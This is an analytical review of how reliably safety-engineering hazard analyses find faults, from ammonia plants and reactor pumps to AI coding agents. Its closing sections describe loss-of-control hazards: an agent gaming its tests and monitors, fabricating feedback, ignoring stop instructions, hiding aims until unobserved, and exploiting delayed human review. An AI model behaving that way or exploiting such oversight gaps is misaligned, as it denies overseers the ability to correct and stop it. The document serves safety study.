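The teams agreed on the order of the accidents but not on their frequencies. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, estimates ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ a year (once in 50 million years) to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year (once in 2,500 years).

Much of this 20,000-fold gap had mundane causes. The team with the lowest estimate assumed 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year. It took the chance of a break as one in ten million per metre per year, which gives

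10⁻⁷ × 100 × (20 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

The team with the highest estimate counted only 10 metres of pipe, while other teams assumed 800 or 900 metres. But it assumed that the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year and included damage from external impacts, which dominated its result. Plant staff could have measured the pipe and checked its hours of use in a logbook.

Lauridsen and colleagues therefore had the six teams recalculate using shared assumptions, such as pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after the recalculation.

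| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

They conclude that the spread fell to one or two factors of ten for everything except the truck's unloading arm, but their figures show two more exceptions. The spread for the ship's arm stayed above 600, and the spread for the truck tank grew about twentyfold because one team's estimate rose more than six hundredfold in the recalculation.

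Estimates for the truck's unloading arm differ by a factor of 14,000, mostly because of one team. That team divided the accident into four causes: the arm itself breaks, the truck moves unintentionally, a flange (the rim where two pipes join) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three. Its guesses dominated its total, which was 350 times higher than the next highest estimate. Without that team, the estimates would differ by a factor of 40.

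The outlying estimate may well be too high, but the team reached it by listing more ways for the accident to happen. One of them, a truck driving off while still connected, is plausible. An analyst who discards the number should at least keep the list of causes.

The spread matters for some decisions but not others. All six teams put the plant above the Dutch limit for accidents that kill many people at once, although the coordinators had invented an unusually dense population around it. But a planner who wanted to keep houses out of reach of lethal concentrations from a burst pressurised tank would clear 570 metres around the tank using one team's figures and 3,800 metres using another's.

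The teams' estimates of how far an accident would reach differed most where the science was least settled. If a ship's tank ruptures, liquid ammonia pours onto the water, where some of it dissolves and some evaporates. Estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Estimates of how far away the cloud could kill people in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. This part of the exercise probably resembles misalignment most closely, because there is no settled theory of which aims a given training process will produce.

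In an earlier exercise, between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams analysed the risks of an ammonia installation and also got very different final results. Markert and colleagues write that the organisers could not analyse the causes of the differences in enough detail. According to an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plan included having the consultancy Technica and the Dutch environment ministry each run the same software on the same installation. That part would be worth repeating, because it would show how far two teams differ when they share a method as well as a plant.

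*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviewed the European benchmark exercises and found that estimates for the same event often differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by a factor of a million. It found no study with the opposite result. The paper argues that a method has to be reliable before it can be accurate, since two very different answers cannot both be right. The recalculation for the 10-inch pipe softens this criticism, because the teams nearly agreed once they were describing the same pipe. But an ordinary company employs only one team, so no other team can point out that it has used the wrong length.

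Experience rarely exposes the error either. Rae and colleagues point out that forty years without an accident provide almost no evidence for a prediction of one accident in a million years. If the true rate were one in a thousand years, the plant would still have a 96% chance of having no accident in those forty years.

Rae and colleagues still see a use for several conflicting assessments. Each may reveal something about the system, so hiring analysts with different backgrounds could be a cost-effective way to learn about it even if nobody trusts the final numbers. The team that thought of the moving truck is a good example.

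### Fault trees and shared causes

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped to run ASSURANCE, had already organised benchmarks on nuclear safety. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the sequence of events in an accident.

In an early exercise on system reliability, each team gave an error range to show how far off its estimate might be. Lauridsen and colleagues write that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. For example, one team might put a failure rate between 1 and 3 in 10,000 while another puts it between 20 and 60 in 10,000. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. This is worrying for anyone who reads a single risk report, because its error range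 may understate how far off the estimate is.

This is probably because a team's error range covers uncertainty about the numbers in its model, but not about whether it should have built a different model. If a fault tree has no branch for a cause, that cause adds nothing to the estimate or the error range.

The ASSURANCE teams used different kinds of model. Two used published failure rates for whole pieces of equipment. Others built fault trees, event trees (which work forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes) or both. The models shared only some of their basic events, so Lauridsen and colleagues could not give even two of them identical inputs to find out how much of the spread came from the models themselves.

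Analysts can easily leave out the branch for a common cause, a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once. In the Joint Research Centre's second reliability benchmark, ten teams studied common causes in the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup water supply that helps remove heat from the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), they had to identify, model and quantify failures that depend on one another.

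Shared causes of failure deserved their own benchmark because they can make two safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose one in ten of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that always disables both. That cause alone disables both 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 1,000. Separate failures coincide another 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or about 0.00008. In total, both safeguards fail together about once in 925, nearly eleven times as often as if all their failures were independent.

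Adding a third safeguard of the same kind helps much less than one would hope:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In a fault tree, the common cause belongs in a separate branch under an OR gate, next to the AND gate that joins the separate failures, so it forms a minimal cut set by itself. A team that omits this branch will underestimate the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000. Two teams that both include it can still differ about fivefold if one assumes that the common cause accounts for 1% of failures and the other assumes 10%.

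Analysts can also be too pessimistic. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), an account by one of the contractors, warns of two types of error analysts can make when they apply data to a system with a different number of backups, both of which lead to extremely pessimistic results.

Common-cause failures are rare, so nuclear organisations from several countries pool their reports of them. In *OECD/NEA International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, the largest single contributor is faulty testing or maintenance caused by wrong or incomplete procedures. The paper also reports that an event was less likely to disable a whole group of components when the group had more backups. Redundancy is therefore a strong defence, but cannot rule out a complete failure on its own. At Buncefield, for example, a second high-level switch of the same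 design would probably not have stopped Tank 912 from overflowing, because the same technicians would have left off its padlock too.

Teams of analysts are also a kind of safeguard, so the same calculation applies to them. If each of two independent teams misses a certain hazard one time in ten, both miss it one time in 100. If half of each team's misses come from something they share, such as an industry assumption or an incomplete drawing, both miss it about one time in 19. The seven ASSURANCE teams shared documents, a visit and workshops, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they missed nothing.

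### Comparing the methods with real accidents

Only accidents or working experience can show what a whole group of teams has missed. Suokas observed in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988) that people often criticised hazard studies as incomplete but that hardly anyone had tested them scientifically. Rae and colleagues found much the same lack of evidence 26 years later.

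Suokas was one of the few who tested these methods. His dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, examined HAZOP and a method for studying hazards in people's everyday work. He had analysts study the same object independently, and compared the methods' results with each other and with actual accidents. He concluded that the studies produced a lot of valuable information but had obvious gaps. One of the main reasons for the gaps was that the methods work more like rules of thumb than like an algorithm, which Mocellin and colleagues also argue about HAZOP.

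An algorithm would be perfectly reliable, giving every team the same results from the same models, but it could still miss hazards. *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction* (1985), another Finnish study, compared a HAZOP with fault trees that a computer had built from models of the plant's components. The computer identified some causes more accurately than the HAZOP had, but it missed some deviations, mainly because the component models were incomplete. Running the program again on the same models would repeat those omissions.

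The most useful figures come from Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988). They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 incidents from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors each of four methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. Two of the methods were HAZOP and FMEA, and the other two concentrated on human error and management failures.

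| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| People's actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

The methods would have missed about a third of the physical factors and two thirds of the management and information factors. The hardest to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of what the process was doing. In the nuclear data, maintenance and testing appear to be the largest source of common-cause failures, so a team may be most likely to overlook the errors that can disable several safeguards at once.

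Suokas and Pyy also expected the methods to cover management and information factors mostly at a general level, and less often in a form specific to the incident. A worksheet would therefore often have listed the general class of such a factor without describing the specific mechanism.

It is unclear how far these percentages apply to AI. The physical figure comes from equipment that engineers had decades of experience with, so it is probably too optimistic for a trained model. The other two may be closer if the analogy holds, since a wrongly learned goal is more like a bad instruction or a misread situation than a cracked pipe.

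The figures also depend on hindsight, because Suokas and Pyy read what had happened at each plant and then decided whether a HAZOP would have found it. The true shares may therefore be lower.

Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP*, a more recent review, that many accidents have followed scenarios that nobody thought of in the original analysis. They recommend adding scenarios from near misses and upsets while the plant is running, and Suokas and Pyy likewise recommend collecting operating experience systematically. This is good advice for a plant that has small upsets before a large accident, but it gives less protection against an AI system that behaves well whenever somebody is collecting the data.

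## Finding a known turbine fault without being told of it

The methods that Suokas and Pyy examined were weakest on management and information. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since about 2004, concentrates on these. It treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then for reasons a person or computer might give them even when every part is working.

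*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios. An emergency cooling pump in a nuclear plant is a good example because researchers tested the method on it.

### Four steps for a cooling pump

Some boiling-water reactors have a high-pressure coolant injection pump, which forces water into the reactor when the level inside falls too low. Steam from the reactor turns a turbine, which drives the pump. The steam first passes through a steam admission valve, which opens in an emergency, and a governor valve, which regulates the turbine's speed. A digital controller compares the water flow with a target of about 5,000 gallons a minute and adjusts the governor valve.

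In the first step, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or lost electricity, and then list the hazards. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than the other methods do, to mean a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard for this pump is "equipment operated beyond limits". A sticking valve is not a hazard in this sense, though it might cause one.

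In the second step, they draw who or what controls what. Here is a simplified version for the pump:

```
Operator
   │  chooses automatic or manual, sets the target flow
   ▼
Flow controller  ◄── feedback: enable signal, water flow,
   │                 turbine speed, valve position
   │  opens or closes the governor valve
   ▼
Governor valve ──► turbine ──► pump ──► water into the reactor
```

A switch on the steam admission valve sends the enable signal, which activates the controller once the valve has started to open. The full diagram also gives the controller a "process model", a representation of what the plant is doing. This model consists of beliefs if the controller is a human operator, or stored values if it is a computer, and either can be wrong.

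In the third step, the analysts take each command and go through four ways in which it could be unsafe. These examples are for the command to open the governor valve further:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when the plant needs it | The reactor is short of water and the valve stays closed |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The turbine is already running too fast |
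| The timing or order is wrong | The valve opens only after the water has fallen too low |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The valve keeps opening after the flow has reached its target |

A command can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. If too little water is flowing and the turbine is already spinning too fast, a controller that responds only to the flow will open the valve further, which increases the flow but also speeds up the turbine.

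In the fourth step, the analysts ask why a controller would give the unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, a later set of slides by Thomas, contains part of the real analysis of this pump. It lists 14 possible causes, under bad feedback alone, for the command to open the valve when the turbine is too fast. Some involve a broken part, such as a failed flow sensor. In others all the parts work, for example when the flow goes outside the range a working sensor can measure.

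### The incident and the methods

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had heard from its members that their usual methods did not work well enough for digital controls. EPRI's team described the problem to advisers to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, in a meeting transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). A plant would install a digital system, run it without trouble for a year and then have an unexpected shutdown. Sometimes the engineers found afterwards that their FMEA had missed a failure mode. In other cases every component had done what it was supposed to do, but the system as a whole had done the wrong thing.

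EPRI applied six methods to each of two designs that had been involved in real incidents. Two of the methods were design FMEA, which starts from parts, and functional FMEA, which starts from what the system has to do. The other four were fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, a newer method with some military use.

No component failed in the pump incident. Thomas's graph marks the emergency signal at 0% and the enable signal at 17%, which are apparently positions of the steam admission valve. The valve was therefore already letting steam through before the controller became active. Thomas matches the incident to "Hazardous Control Action No. 2", in which the controller opens the governor valve further during an accident even though the turbine is spinning too fast. One listed cause is an enable signal that arrives too late because somebody set the switch too high.

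The slides do not explain how the delay made the turbine run too fast, but the entry fits the graph well. On the scale of class, mechanism and test, the entry reaches the level of mechanism. It also leads almost directly to a test: opening the steam admission valve, timing the enable signal and recording the turbine's speed.

Two of the other methods pointed to the right part of the system but did not identify the mechanism. In the functional FMEA, the team started with the function of injecting water and asked what would happen if the plant performed it partially, too much, intermittently or when it wasn't wanted. They ended the worksheet by recommending a design FMEA of the flow controller. Dave Blanchard, the team's fault-tree specialist, went through the failures in an existing risk model and found that the digital controls affected only the governor valve failures. EPRI's guideline let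 an engineer switch to another method at either point, so it would be unfair to count either result as a plain miss.

Thomas's slides give a result only for STPA. They support the claim that STPA found the fault, but not the stronger claim that the other five methods missed it.

### The dropped screw

EPRI's other example had a different result. The NRC transcript describes a plant that needed four pumps to run at full power. The pumps supplied cooling water to the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. Their digital controls had duplicate communication modules. When one module failed, technicians opened the cabinet to remove it and dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane (the board that the modules plug into) and disabled the second module. The valves in that half of the system were designed to close when they lost their signal, so two pumps stopped supplying water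 and the plant shut down.

The design FMEA had concluded that if the working controller failed, the standby would take over with no effect on the plant. It considered failures one at a time, so it did not cover the standby failing as well. The fault tree's minimal cut sets showed that losing two modules was enough to stop the plant. In the HAZOP, the team then asked what would happen with "no" signal and identified a failed backplane, which could cause both modules to fail together. Bruce Geddes, who had about 30 years of experience with plant controls, admitted that the team could and should have found this in the design FMEA.

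HAZOP did well on a hardware fault, and STPA on a fault that involved no broken hardware. In response, EPRI's team sensibly recommended combining methods, with a reasonable effort on each, instead of pushing one to its limit.

John Stetkar, a member of the committee, blamed the analyst for the missing question about the standby, saying the method could in principle have included it. He also noticed a gap in the published fault-tree example, which was meant to teach other engineers. A table of ways the pumps' valves could fail listed "fail to remain open", "fail to close" and "fail to open", but not the equally obvious "fail to remain closed". Blanchard thought the full fault tree had included that failure and could not explain why the table did not.

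### How blind the test was

Thomas calls the pump analysis a "blind test", and another set of slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, describes a blind study to find out which of several methods could identify the accident. A blind test is much better than the usual practice of applying a method to a well-known accident, because an analyst who knows that the enable signal came late will naturally look for late signals.

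However, Geddes told the committee that the team had picked both examples from incidents it had already researched. The team tried HAZOP on the cooling-water system to see whether it would find the reported event, so the people in that exercise knew the answer. Somebody may well have kept the pump's incident from Thomas, but his slides do not record who did so or what he knew about why the team chose that pump. Even just knowing that a design has had an accident helps the analyst, because it gives them a reason to keep looking.

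The analysts' experience also differed greatly between methods. Thomas had studied STPA under Leveson and had just finished a doctorate on hazard analysis, and EPRI's project manager introduced him as one of the world's experts on STPA. But HAZOP was new to the team, and an engineer from the submarine side of Rolls-Royce had to take them through it at least twice. As with FMEA and SWIFT in the London clinics, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. A fairer test would have experts in each method apply it without being told of the incident.

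A single incident is also too few to show how reliably a method finds such faults. A method that finds them half the time has an even chance of passing one test. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts, each with a different incident, would rule out rates below about 74%. The incidents would also have to be chosen in advance, because advocates are more likely to present successes than failures.

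Finding the fault also doesn't mean that anybody would have fixed it. The late enable signal is one of 14 causes for one unsafe command, and the complete analysis covers many more. An engineer with plenty of time would check them all, but a busy one might have started with another cause, such as the failed flow sensor.

### Twenty-one students and an aircraft system

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using equally inexperienced analysts. The analysts were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system after two hours of training in that method. The students did not know the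 hypotheses.

Their task was to write safety requirements for the software. For the train doors, one might be that the controller must never open them while the train is moving. The averages were:

| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements written | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

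STPA scored highest on both measures of effectiveness and took the longest. Students using STPA wrote 36% more requirements than those using FMEA, but only about 10% more per minute. They may have been short of time, because the limit was two hours.

The paper calls the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers found. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, and the sum would be higher if two methods had produced the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Either the methods never produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total counted repeats separately. If it counted repeats separately, the figure measures how much the students wrote using each method. A trivial requirement counts as much as one that would prevent a collision, and nobody compared the lists with real accidents.

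The row for types is more informative, since a group cannot improve it by rewording the same item. Even so, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took part of their classification from Leveson's list of control flaws, which may favour the method built around that list. FMEA scored nearly as high, and each average comes from only three of the nine group reports.

The experiment does rule out one possible explanation for the pump result, that STPA works only when an expert like Thomas applies it. Beginners could benefit from using it after two hours of training. The experiment doesn't show how consistent results are between teams, because no two groups used the same method on the same system.

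An earlier comparison also used an aircraft collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, which warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and advises them how to avoid it. The research organisation MITRE had already made a fault tree for TCAS II for the US aviation regulator. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to the same system and judged the result more comprehensive and complete than the fault tree.

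The fault tree was a strong basis for comparison, and Leveson describes it as first-rate. But she invented the competing method, applied it with the fault tree available, and then judged the two analyses. A second look at a system will often add something, whatever the method. Her judgment would be more convincing if MITRE's analysts had examined both analyses and agreed.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

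The accidents that STPA's advocates want to prevent make a stronger case for it than these comparisons do. Leveson argues that most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events, usually starting with a failure or an error. They can therefore miss accidents caused by interactions between working parts. Her examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 even though its sensors and software worked as specified. Most likely, its leg sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, the software treated this as a touchdown, and the engines shut down about 40 metres above the ground.

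Engineers could once test nearly every way a simple system might behave. Leveson argues that software has made this impossible for many systems, and that adding backups can make matters worse by adding complexity. Thomas presents a chart, without numbers, in which accidents without component failures make up a growing share of accidents since the 1970s. He also quotes Joseph Miller, who observed that recalls in the car industry typically come from missed or unverified requirements and seldom from failed components.

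This seems right about the kind of accident but overstated about the older methods. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the NRC committee, pointed out that engineering standards define a failure as a deviation from requirements, so a system can fail even when none of its parts has failed. Thomas replied that the requirements themselves may be wrong. Hecht answered that a wrong requirement for a part would then conflict with a higher-level requirement for the whole system. On Hecht's view, the pump did fail, because its turbine was not supposed to run too fast.

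The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a team writes down. An analyst can add a box for "enable signal arrives late" to a fault tree. Some versions of HAZOP have guide words for timing, and the functional FMEA covers unintended actions. But STPA requires analysts to consider a late or badly timed command whether or not they can imagine a part breaking, while an analyst working from a parts list can finish without considering one.

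The case where the two AI agents delete files by each following its instructions would be an accident of this type, which is why engineers have begun to try STPA on AI agents.

### Whether two STPA teams would agree

There seems to be no published study that compares what separate teams found when they applied STPA to the same system. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest thing, a training project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which 59 staff members attended seminars and workshops on the method. The report concludes that participants could use STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and that a small team with varied backgrounds "can achieve consistent results".

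The report gives no overlap figures to support that conclusion, so it is an impression from the workshops. It also fits poorly with a later part of the report, written by the NRC staff themselves, who noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it and that they did not yet understand how much. They also had no criteria for judging a team's competence. Thomas and colleagues recommend an experienced facilitator, which would probably help, although teams that share a facilitator may also share that person's habits.

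A proper study would be fairly cheap. Several teams could receive the pump's drawings, but not its history, then draw their own control structures and list the unsafe commands. The diagrams deserve as much attention as the lists, because an omission in a diagram affects the rest of the analysis, as it did in the London clinics. An STPA team that forgot to draw the enable signal would be unlikely to ask what happens when it arrives late.

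## Safety-engineering methods applied to an AI coding agent

OpenAI trained Codex, a language model, on public code to write software. Unlike the engineers who analysed the cooling pump, OpenAI's team could not look up what its system was able to do, so it began its hazard analysis by testing the model. Codex coped with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it did badly at programs in which several processes run at once. The team then listed hazards, rated each for severity and probability, proposed safeguards and rated the hazards again. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) summarised the analysis, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method.

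One row of the worksheet covers misalignment, which the team took to mean behaviour that doesn't match the user's intent. In the row's example, a programmer gives Codex buggy code, and Codex continues it with more bugs. The team rated this 2B (critical and probable), which on their scale is unacceptable and means stopping operations. With safeguards such as security scanning, the rating improved to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior managers.

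That row identifies a mechanism, because it describes what triggers the bad code. An engineer could test it by giving the model matching prompts with and without a bug. The team proposed more general checks: human evaluation and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Their other alignment hazard, solutions that look correct but don't do the task, is closer to a class, because it doesn't specify when this would happen.

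Ratings based on measured abilities go out of date, although those abilities were a sensible place to start. The team rated it improbable that someone would use Codex to help build a weapons system, because the model could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was often working on tasks that lasted hours or a whole day.

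Carlucci and colleagues analysed an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. They studied the whole system around the agent, including the developers who instruct it, the people and programs that check its work, and the managers who set the rules. They focused on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

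AI companies don't publish full details of how they run such agents, so the team described a generic company based on current laws and public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their findings apply to that generic company, and they do not claim that any real one has the same weaknesses.

They considered HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees but rejected all three without trying them. In their view, HAZOP needs well-defined parts with a clear design intention, FMEA looks at one component at a time, and a fault tree needs a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. These are fair objections, but HAZOP found a fault in the power-plant exercise that the design FMEA had missed, so a HAZOP would have been worth running for comparison.

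### Gaps in the published rules

The first of their three methods was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers use on a system that exists only as a written description. They go through the description and record who controls what, and how the controller learns the result. Anything missing counts as a finding. Here are two of the 21 control relationships from the imagined company, in simplified form:

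| Who decides | What they do | How they learn the result |
|---|---|---|
| Human code reviewer | Approves or rejects code before it joins the company's shared code | Sees the change and the results of automated checks |
| Not stated | Pauses or restricts a model that the company no longer trusts | Not stated |

The analysis found about 50 gaps. Companies say a lot about their technical safeguards, so the gaps in that area mostly concern whether the safeguards are sufficient, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code.

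Companies say much less about who is in charge. Their documents don't name anyone responsible for maintaining the rules on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing a model, or reporting incidents to the regulator. They also don't identify who writes or updates the rules that several automated safeguards enforce.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that someone can expand a model's use by approving it before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to reduce its use. Their table partly contradicts this, because it lets an executive safety officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that the documents don't name anyone who can withdraw a model that staff are already using.

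The team acknowledges that something missing from the documents may still exist in the company. An auditor could easily check by asking who has the authority to take the model out of service tonight, and then phoning that person. This would show whether anyone has the job of stopping a misaligned model, but it would not detect the misalignment itself.

### Eight hazards and a late shutdown

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simpler diagram with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. They identified eight hazards:

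- The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
- Its work enters the shared code without an effective independent check.
- Monitoring data reaches people only after automated tools have filtered it.
- The safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond those it was validated for.
- It acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene.
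- It influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge it.
- Other systems depend on it so much that nobody can safely shut it down or undo its changes.

None of the eight hazards describes the agent's goals, because STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system. Limiting the agent's permissions helps against careless errors, misunderstandings and hostile goals, so engineers can do it without knowing which of these is present. But a team could address all eight hazards without investigating what goals the model had learned.

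The researchers then went through seven commands and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. In their main example, the safety team orders the agent to be shut down only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because somebody sees the problem but has to wait for approval, or because the warning is delayed or lost on its way to the safety team.

Where companies give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, so the first action in an eight-hour session would be about eight and a half hours old when it is reviewed. This delay applies only to actions that get past the safeguards companies use to block some actions immediately.

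This finding describes a mechanism, and the company can test it by running a harmless session designed to set off the alarm and timing how long it takes somebody to stop the agent. A HAZOP team whose guide words covered timing could probably have found the same problem by combining LATE with "shutdown", so the example is weak evidence that the company needs STPA in particular.

The worksheet also appears to contain a mistake. It links the late shutdown to three hazards, but not to the one that seems most relevant, an agent that acts faster than its overseers can intervene. An engineer who looked up everything under that hazard would miss the late shutdown, which is the paper's main example.

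### Safeguards that weaken without failing

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for systems that deteriorate through ordinary use. Analysts divide the work into activities and record what each one needs and produces. They then ask how each activity's results normally vary, and what happens when several activities produce barely acceptable results at the same time.

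Carlucci and colleagues used six activities, such as writing code with the agent, adding the code to the shared store and monitoring the agent, and found four patterns. They also suggest that companies track figures such as the number of exceptions to the rules and the time from an alarm to a response. The last column of the table adds a possible test for each pattern.

| Pattern | How the safeguards weaken | Possible test |
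|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that seem useless and leave review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows | Plant similar harmless defects every few months and count how many get through |
| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old one | Repeat the monitoring tests before staff start using the new model |
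| Codebase saturation | The agent's code, tests and documents gradually become the standard for judging its later work | Keep a set of tests that people wrote and the agent cannot change |
| Anchored review | The agent's explanation arrives with its code, so the reviewer checks whether the code fits the explanation | Show some reviewers the code alone and compare how many planted defects they find |

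All four describe a mechanism, and correlated drift may be the most serious because it affects every safeguard in the same direction. Suppose three independent checks each miss a dangerous change one time in ten. All three then miss it one time in 1,000. If the same pressure doubles each check's miss rate to one in five, all three miss it one time in 125, so dangerous changes get through eight times as often.

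The patterns are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them. Analysts are supposed to apply FRAM by watching people work, but this team had only public descriptions of how the work should go. They claim that the agent's explanation sways even a careful reviewer. An experiment could settle this, but they don't offer one. They did discard two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management, which suggests that they weren't keeping everything the method produced.

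### An agent that works against its safeguards

FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which strategically changed its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. The FRAM analysis therefore does not cover deceptive misalignment. The four weaknesses would still exist with a deceptive agent, and would probably matter more, but analysts could not use FRAM to work out how the agent would respond to them.

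STPA doesn't make this assumption. A controller in an STPA diagram can have the wrong goal or receive false feedback. The team's final list of 35 general causes includes fabricated feedback and an agent that works around a restriction, so it covers general classes of strategic behaviour.

A more specific cause among the 35 is that the agent has learned to value finishing a task over obeying an instruction to stop. This cause includes both a wrongly learned goal and a mechanism, and it is easy to test by cancelling tasks at different stages and checking whether the agent stops.

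The analysis is weakest on the agent writing harmful code, such as a deliberate security hole. The only cause it gives is over-trust, in which a controller grows confident from past performance and stops checking. That may explain why a reviewer would accept the code, but not why the agent would write it. The analysis lists five other causes under the agent *failing* to write code, where some make little sense. One is that code that is safe by itself creates a weakness when combined with existing code. The team may have swapped two labels. Correcting them would give harmful code five more causes, but none of these involves an agent with a hidden aim.

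The omission seems to come from this analysis and not from STPA itself, because an earlier study using the method did include hidden aims. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-related prompts for people carrying out an STPA. Several concern false beliefs that a human controller might have about an AI system. In one prompt, the system formed a different goal during training and the tests did not reveal it. In another, the system recognises when people are evaluating it and behaves well until it is unlikely to be caught.

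The second of these comes close to describing the mechanism of deceptive misalignment, but it doesn't include a test. AI safety researchers had already been discussing both ideas for years, and STPA contributed a category for them, the controller's mistaken beliefs. This is useful to an engineer who has never heard of deceptive misalignment, but it would help much less with a kind of misalignment that nobody had described yet.

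Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in private chats. In one scenario, training has taught the agent to value privacy so highly that it doesn't report a threat if the report would identify somebody. The mechanism is clear, and the agency could test for it with pairs of threatening chats that differ only in whether a report would identify the people involved. However, the researchers invented both the agent and its training, so they knew which value would cause trouble, while an analyst studying a real model would have to guess.

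The paper states that its framework does not attempt to solve alignment and that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee completeness. It also leaves out systems with several interacting AI agents, so its prompts would not cover the case where two agents delete files by each following instructions.

### Different analysts and repeated runs

Carlucci and colleagues write that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They fairly describe this as a standard property of such methods rather than a flaw in their own work, but it can still do harm. The two hospital teams in London had only about 20% of their identified failures in common, even though they could observe the process they were analyzing.

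The two STPA studies of loss of control can't show how large the differences would be, because they analysed different systems and weren't independent, since Sean Fillingham co-wrote both. Still, given the shared author, it is striking that only one study includes deceptive misalignment as a cause.

A study with several separate teams, like the one outlined for the cooling pump, would be easy to arrange here because Carlucci and colleagues published the description of their imagined company. Someone who didn't know which team had written which list could match entries across the lists.

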